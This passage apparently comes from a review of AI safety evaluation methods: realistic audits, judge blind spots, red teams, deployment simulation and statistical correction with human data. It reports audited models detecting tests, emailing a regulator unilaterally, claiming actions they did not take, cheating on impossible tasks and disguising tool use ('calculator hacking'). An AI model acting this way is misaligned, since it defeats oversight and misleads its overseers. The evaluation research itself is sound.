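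The most extensive attempt to make audits realistic comes from Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They studied the effect of more computation on a random 50 of their initial 149 seeds. In their method, called critique refinement, the auditor drafted four possible actions at each turn. A copy of the target criticised each draft, the auditor revised it, and the two repeated this once. Copies of the target then chose the most realistic draft.

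DISH runs the target inside real programming software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, while the auditor controls what the target receives. It was tested on 12 programming seeds and 12 rewordings. The table gives realism win rates.

| Target | Ordinary audit, 149 seeds | With critique refinement | Ordinary audit, programming seeds | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
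| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, although the gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The stronger models still picked out nearly every audit. Whether a model mentioned a test was a poor guide to whether it could recognize one. In a variant with 11 rounds of criticism, Opus 4.7's score for mentioning a test fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%, but it still identified the audit in 89% of pairs.

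Realism also changed which failures the audits found. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the ordinary audits was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator after a blunt order to ignore wrongdoing. The realistic audits put less pressure on the target and gave it someone to consult, so GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally and its misbehaviour score fell. The other three models' scores rose. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests buried in routine work, frequently after noting the problem in its reasoning, and Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't.

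Critique refinement also made the auditor follow its instructions less closely, especially when GPT-5.5 was the critic. About 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms took account of the seed's purpose, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. The researchers also tried spending a similar amount on longer audits, with 235 turns instead of 30. The worst conversation from each long audit contained more misbehaviour than the refined audit did, but was less realistic. Longer audits may be the better use of the money if a developer doubts that test recognition is the only reason the target behaves well.

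### When a codebase reduced the behaviour found

Giving auditors real materials can also make them find less misbehaviour. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) had Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each audit Grok 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash on programming tasks, with about 20 audits for each combination. Three judges from other model families scored the misbehaviour from 1 to 10. In one condition, the auditor could draw on the real codebase of a tool that checks database scripts for security problems.

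When Grok was the auditor, the codebase lowered the average score for cheating on impossible tasks from 4.8 to 1.3 for Grok and from 3.9 to 1.8 for DeepSeek. When GPT-5.6 was the auditor, the scores were already below 2 and hardly changed. Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment with Kissane and colleagues' seeds and materials, and scores fell in three of the four pairs. The drop was not statistically significant under the earlier study's yes-or-no grading.

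The codebase may have limited the auditor to a situation that gave the target little reason to cheat. Or the target may cheat less when the code looks real, which would make the lower score more accurate. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the auditor wrote a new scenario each time. Researchers could test them by keeping a successful scenario fixed and replacing only the invented code with real code.

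Auditors can miss much of a target's cheating. When they received records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, GPT-5.6's average cheating score for Grok rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when they received only the benchmark's abstract. The original 1.7 was therefore a poor measure of how readily Grok would cheat, since a short description of the problem was enough for the same auditor to find much more cheating. The increase did not appear with Kissane and colleagues' seeds, which already described the impossible tests.

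### Repeating an audit with other models

If an auditor and a target share a blind spot, an auditor from a different model family should find failures that one from the target's own family misses. The results for sycophancy fit that pattern. Sycophancy here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. The table gives Slater and colleagues' average scores.

| Material given to the auditor | Grok audits Grok | GPT-5.6 audits Grok | Grok audits DeepSeek | GPT-5.6 audits DeepSeek |
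|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Codebase | 2.8 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Records of the target | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 7.1 |

As an auditor, Grok found less sycophancy in Grok than GPT-5.6 did, but more in DeepSeek, so it wasn't simply a weaker auditor. Leniency from a related judge can't explain the difference either, because none of the judges came from either auditor's model family. With the codebase, the two auditors disagreed about which target was more sycophantic.

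This suggests a shared blind spot, but Slater and colleagues did not set out to test for one, and there is only one related pair. GPT-5.6 may instead apply a kind of pressure that works on Grok. The cheating results do not show the same pattern, since without extra material Grok found more cheating than GPT-5.6 did in both targets. GPT-5.6 could not be compared on harmful requests because OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of those audits, which shows that an auditor's own restrictions can also create a blind spot.

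Anthropic has taken some precautions against related models sharing errors. For *Petri 2.0*, two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran 181 seeds on every target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored every transcript. Averaging the scores reduces the influence of any one judge, but it hides cases where only an unrelated judge objected, which would be the most useful for detecting shared errors.

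Anthropic ran its internal audit of Claude Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 as the investigator and judge, and again with Mythos Preview itself in both roles. *Automated Behavioral Audit* reports that the trends were consistent and showed no sign of self-favouring. But both are Claude models, so a blind spot common to Claude models would affect both audits. *Section 4b*, a summary of a later part of the same system card, describes a test in which learning that Claude had written a transcript raised the two models' ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This test measures whether judges favour transcripts because they carry Claude's name. A judge without that bias could still miss the same errors as the model it is judging.

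Audits of the same model can disagree. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's tests showed Opus 4.8 mentioning evaluations more than recent models had, while Petri showed the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

Human reviewers have checked some of the judges' verdicts. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by the four models they tested, and every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared judges' labels with their own on 65 transcripts that at least one judge had flagged for evaluation awareness. Like the human review of ToolEmu's results, both checks covered only cases that a model had flagged. To find failures that every judge missed, people would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

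### Human and automated red teams

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and its members can be people or programs. Comparing the two by the share of attacks that succeed is difficult. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that human contestants range from experts to beginners, and that a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts. An attacker with a low success rate can therefore still find many weaknesses.

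To test whether people and programs find the same failures, researchers could have both work on the same models with similar budgets, pool their findings, and count what each side missed. Comparing success rates, even fairly, would not show this. So far, the evidence is mostly practitioners' opinions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls manual work critical for discovering new attack types. In *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 professional red teamers said they had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. The same interviews suggest that human teams have blind spots too, since few drew on research into how people use the product.

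### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can avoid simulating the user by reusing what real users wrote. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation. It takes a recent ChatGPT conversation, stripped of identifying details, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write a new answer. A grader then checks the answer for misbehaviour. After the model's release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real traffic and compares the rates of misbehaviour.

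In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations. Models could hardly tell the rebuilt conversations from real ones. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
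| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports how well the method forecast changes in disallowed content. Among types whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7.

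OpenAI fixed its forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. The forecasts were closer to the measured rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of the 20 cases, but they were not better overall. Where the rate had changed by at least half, they were closer in 8 of 11 cases. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

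The method can also find new behaviours. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later reconstruction showed that an automated search of the simulated answers would have found it before release. However, this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Accurate forecasts do not show that the grader is right. A GPT-5 model with the same instructions graded the answers before and after release. If it fails to flag some kind of deception, the predicted and observed rates will both be too low but can still match closely. Finding such an error would require people to check the real traffic. The method also tests only one new answer per conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to a model that behaves differently over many turns.

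Agents are harder to test this way, because their tools read and change files, websites and other systems that have since changed. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools. When the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only connections, the simulated tools became realistic enough that a model picked them as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. OpenAI later used more than 54,000 internal programming tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often, though OpenAI notes that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show.

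Outside researchers rarely have access to recent conversations. Using WildChat's older public conversations gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own data. The WildChat estimates still identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. That accuracy is some help to an independent auditor, but far from enough to approve a release.

Rare failures are the main gap. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers can instead build tests around failures that have already happened. OpenAI did this after incidents with a long-running model inside the company, and found that improving the model's performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. To find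 rare failures that have not happened yet, developers still need people or auditing models to try to provoke them.

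## Correcting simulated results with human data

A developer who can run 100 conversations with people and over 1,000 with simulated customers can combine the results. The human conversations correct the simulator's bias, and the simulated ones make the human result more precise. This saves more human labour when a task's simulated outcome is a better predictor of its human outcome. The few correlations researchers have measured between the two suggest modest savings.

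### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method for combining a few real measurements with many predictions from a model. To use it for agent testing, people do a random sample of the tasks. The simulator does the same tasks and many others, with the same agent. The estimated success rate with people is

H + w × (S_all − S_paired),

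where H is the success rate with people, S_all is the simulator's success rate on all tasks, S_paired is its rate on the tasks that people also did, and w is a weight.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of 100 conversations with people. With the simulator, it succeeds on 70% of the same tasks and 74% of all 1,100 tasks. Those 100 tasks were apparently a little harder than average, so with a weight of 0.5 the estimate rises to 60 + 0.5 × (74 − 70) = 62%. A simulator that overstated every success rate by another 10 points would give the same estimate, because the increase would cancel in the subtraction.

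The best weight is the slope of the line that predicts human outcomes from simulated ones, Cov(h, s) / Var(s), where h and s are the two outcomes on a task. This follows from a formula by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*. With that weight, the variance of the estimate, as a share of the variance with human data alone, is

1 − ρ² × N / (N + n).

Here ρ is the correlation between human and simulated outcomes, n is the number of tasks done by both humans and the simulator, and N is the number done only by the simulator. The table uses n = 100 and N = 1,000, and the margins assume a success rate of about 60%.

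| Correlation | Human conversations saved | Human conversations needed without a simulator | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | ±9.6 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 109 | ±9.2 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 129 | ±8.4 |
| 0.8 | 58% | 239 | ±6.2 |

Simulating ten times as many tasks would raise the 8% saving only to 9% and the 58% saving only to 63%. The saving can't exceed ρ², however many tasks are simulated.

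These are best cases, because a developer has to estimate the weight from the same small human sample. The original method always used a weight of 1, which can increase the variance. If human and simulated outcomes vary equally and have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 50% larger than with human data alone. With a good estimate of the best weight, a useless simulator gets a weight near zero and does little damage. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to combining human and model judges, advises against using a judge if the squared correlation, ρ², is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45).

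The guide also recommends choosing at random which items people evaluate and tuning the judge on separate data. The same applies to simulated users. If a developer adjusts the simulator's prompt until the simulator matches the 100 human conversations, its errors on those tasks no longer represent its errors on the other 1,000.

### Why a realistic average is not enough

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with people and 60% with a simulator, but its success on a task with one is unrelated to its success with the other. The simulator's average is correct, but the correlation is zero, so the simulator doesn't reduce the number of human conversations needed. Now suppose that with another simulator, the agent succeeds on every task where it succeeds with people and on half of the tasks where it fails with people. Its success rate with this simulator is 80%, which is 20 points too high,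 but the correlation is 0.61 and the simulator reduces the number of human conversations needed by about a third.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found the first problem in 12 behavioural experiments. They used "digital twins", simulations of particular people, each based on more than 500 of that person's answers. In an experiment on how framing a choice affects decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins. But within each version of the question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction, and even that correlation would reduce the number of human participants needed by at most 7%.

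Agent tests should do better than this because some tasks are hard with any user, so human and simulated outcomes are correlated. The closest available figures come from Dou and colleagues' study of tutoring and document writing, which found rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.36 between simulated and human ratings of single conversations. If the ordinary correlations were similar, the simulator would reduce the number of human ratings needed in the set-up above by 7% to 12%. The much higher correlations for whole groups of conversations don't apply here, because the method pairs individual outcomes.

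Some of the shortfall is due to luck, which no simulator can predict. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 30% of the time on the rest, both with people and with the simulator. Even though this simulator is perfect, a single run of each task has a correlation of only 0.375 with a single human conversation, which saves 13%. Averaging ten simulated runs per task raises the saving to 29%. Since simulated conversations are cheap, repeating tasks may be worth more than adding new ones.

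### When the judge is no better than the agent

The same method can correct a judge model, using human verdicts on a sample of conversations in place of human conversations. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds. The judge can then reduce the number of human verdicts needed by at most half, however many conversations it scores.

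For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 99% of conversations and a judge gives the right verdict in 99%. At best, the judge flags all of the 1% that failed and wrongly flags another 1%. Half of its flags are then false, so people still have to check which ones are real. In this case, ρ² is just under 0.5.

The proof assumes yes-or-no scores, a random sample of true labels and a method that is right on average whatever the judge's biases. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference. The limit loosens when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could in principle reduce the number of true labels needed by up to three-quarters. Choosing which conversations people label, rather than sampling them uniformly, might also help somewhat.

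In tests on a multiple-choice exam and a chatbot benchmark, judges that gave yes-or-no scores stayed within the limit except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Many of these judges saved far less than half.

The evaluator saves even fewer labels when it shares the agent's errors. In the earlier example, the agent and the evaluator are each wrong 10% of the time. The evaluator could save up to 39% of the labels if their errors were independent, but only 18% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, even though its accuracy would be the same.

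Another approach, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops further, uses the judge's separate error rates on successes and failures. In its simplest form, the corrected success rate is

(R − m) / (c − m),

where R is the success rate the judge records, c is the share of real successes it records as successes, and m is the share of real failures it records as successes. In the example with correlated errors, R is 91%, c is 95% and m is 55%, which gives the true rate of 90%. But m is hard to measure when failures are rare. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about 10 failures, and an estimate of m from 10 cases has a margin of about 31 points.

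### When a new agent changes the simulated user

Developers often compare two versions of an agent by testing both on simulated customers with the same profiles, as in a randomised experiment. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the customers may not stay the same. A profile such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves out most details about the person, and the simulator fills them in from the conversation. With the same profile, it may play a serious athlete if a health coach talks about exercise in technical terms, or someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

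User drift can make equally good agents appear to differ. Suppose 60% of athletes and 80% of less active people are satisfied with either coach. If 70% of the technical coach's simulated users are athletes, compared with 30% of the other coach's, the satisfaction rates are 66% and 74%. The other coach appears 8 points better only because the simulator gave it more users who are easy to please.

To test for drift, Lin and colleagues compared two versions of an agent that recommended books and films. One praised each title and the other criticized it. Afterwards, they asked the simulated users about things that a recommendation couldn't change, such as their race, their political party and whether they had already heard of the title. The answers differed between the two versions by widely varying amounts. Two of the older, smaller models showed very little difference in the film test. Some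 difference would appear even without drift, because small samples differ by chance. The two versions also differed more than successive releases of a product usually would, so drift may be smaller in ordinary comparisons.

A fuller profile often reduced the drift. The researchers asked the simulated users for more details, picked one set of answers for each profile, and gave it to the users of both versions in a new run. Details related to the task, such as reading habits, generally helped. General facts such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse, most clearly in a separate survey experiment. The measured difference between the two versions changed over the first few rounds and then settled. This suggests that drift had distorted the original result, but there were no human users to compare the final result against.

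Prediction-powered inference can correct for drift if people talk to both agents, because each agent's measured simulation error then includes the drift. A correction measured with last month's agent may be wrong for this month's, so a developer can't measure it once and reuse it throughout training.

### Three ways to check a simulator

Developers can compare simulators from several model families, keep one simulator out of training, or have people repeat some of the tasks. The table shows which faults each design can detect.

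| Design | Unrealistic simulator | Error shared with the agent | Agent exploiting its simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several simulator families | Only where the simulators differ | Only on cases with known answers, if some models get them right | Yes, if the agent trained with only some of them |
| Simulator kept out of training | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, unless it has the same weakness |
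| People, sampled by difficulty and user group | Yes | Only if someone also checks the outcomes | Yes, if people test the agent before and after training |

Using several model families is the cheapest way to find results that depend on one model's habits. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested how much disagreement between models reveals about their errors. Six models from four families answered 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and comparing their answers can't expose a shared error. Disagreement was more useful for predicting which comparisons between two countries were wrong, because part of the shared error cancels in a comparison. Of the comparisons with a clear verdict, 63.7% were off by more than 10 points. After Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons on which the models disagreed most for people to check,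 54.8% of the rest were still that far off.

Human data corrected errors that disagreement between models could not detect. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five countries from 19.4 to 12.9 points. The figures may not carry over to conversations with agents because they come from single survey answers, but disagreement can miss errors in any set of simulators or judges.

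A cross-simulator test, which uses a simulator kept out of training, is the most direct way to detect exploitation. Developers also have to keep that simulator out of every decision about the agent, because if they repeatedly choose the version that scores best with it, they start fitting the agent to it too.

Human checks can detect all three faults but are expensive, so it matters which tasks people do. A random sample includes too few rare cases. If a user group makes up 5% of customers, 200 random conversations will include only about 10 from it, giving a margin of error of around 30 percentage points. To detect the 11-point gap that Seshadri and colleagues found between speakers of two dialects, a developer would need roughly 300 conversations per group. The developer can recruit extra people from small groups, then weight each group's result by its share of real customers.

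Dividing tasks by difficulty can also make the overall estimate more precise. The best plan allocates human conversations to each category in proportion to its share of tasks multiplied by the standard deviation of what the simulator fails to predict. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 20% are hard, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 38% of the human conversations should go to the hard tasks, which lowers the variance of the estimate by 18% compared with giving them 20%, their share of all tasks. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses a similar rule for surveys and predicts the unexplained variance from earlier studies, so researchers can plan a new survey without a pilot.

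Finding shared errors also requires comparing the outcomes with the database or another independent record. If the human data consist only of customers' satisfaction ratings, prediction-powered inference will estimate satisfaction precisely but won't reveal the hidden failures.
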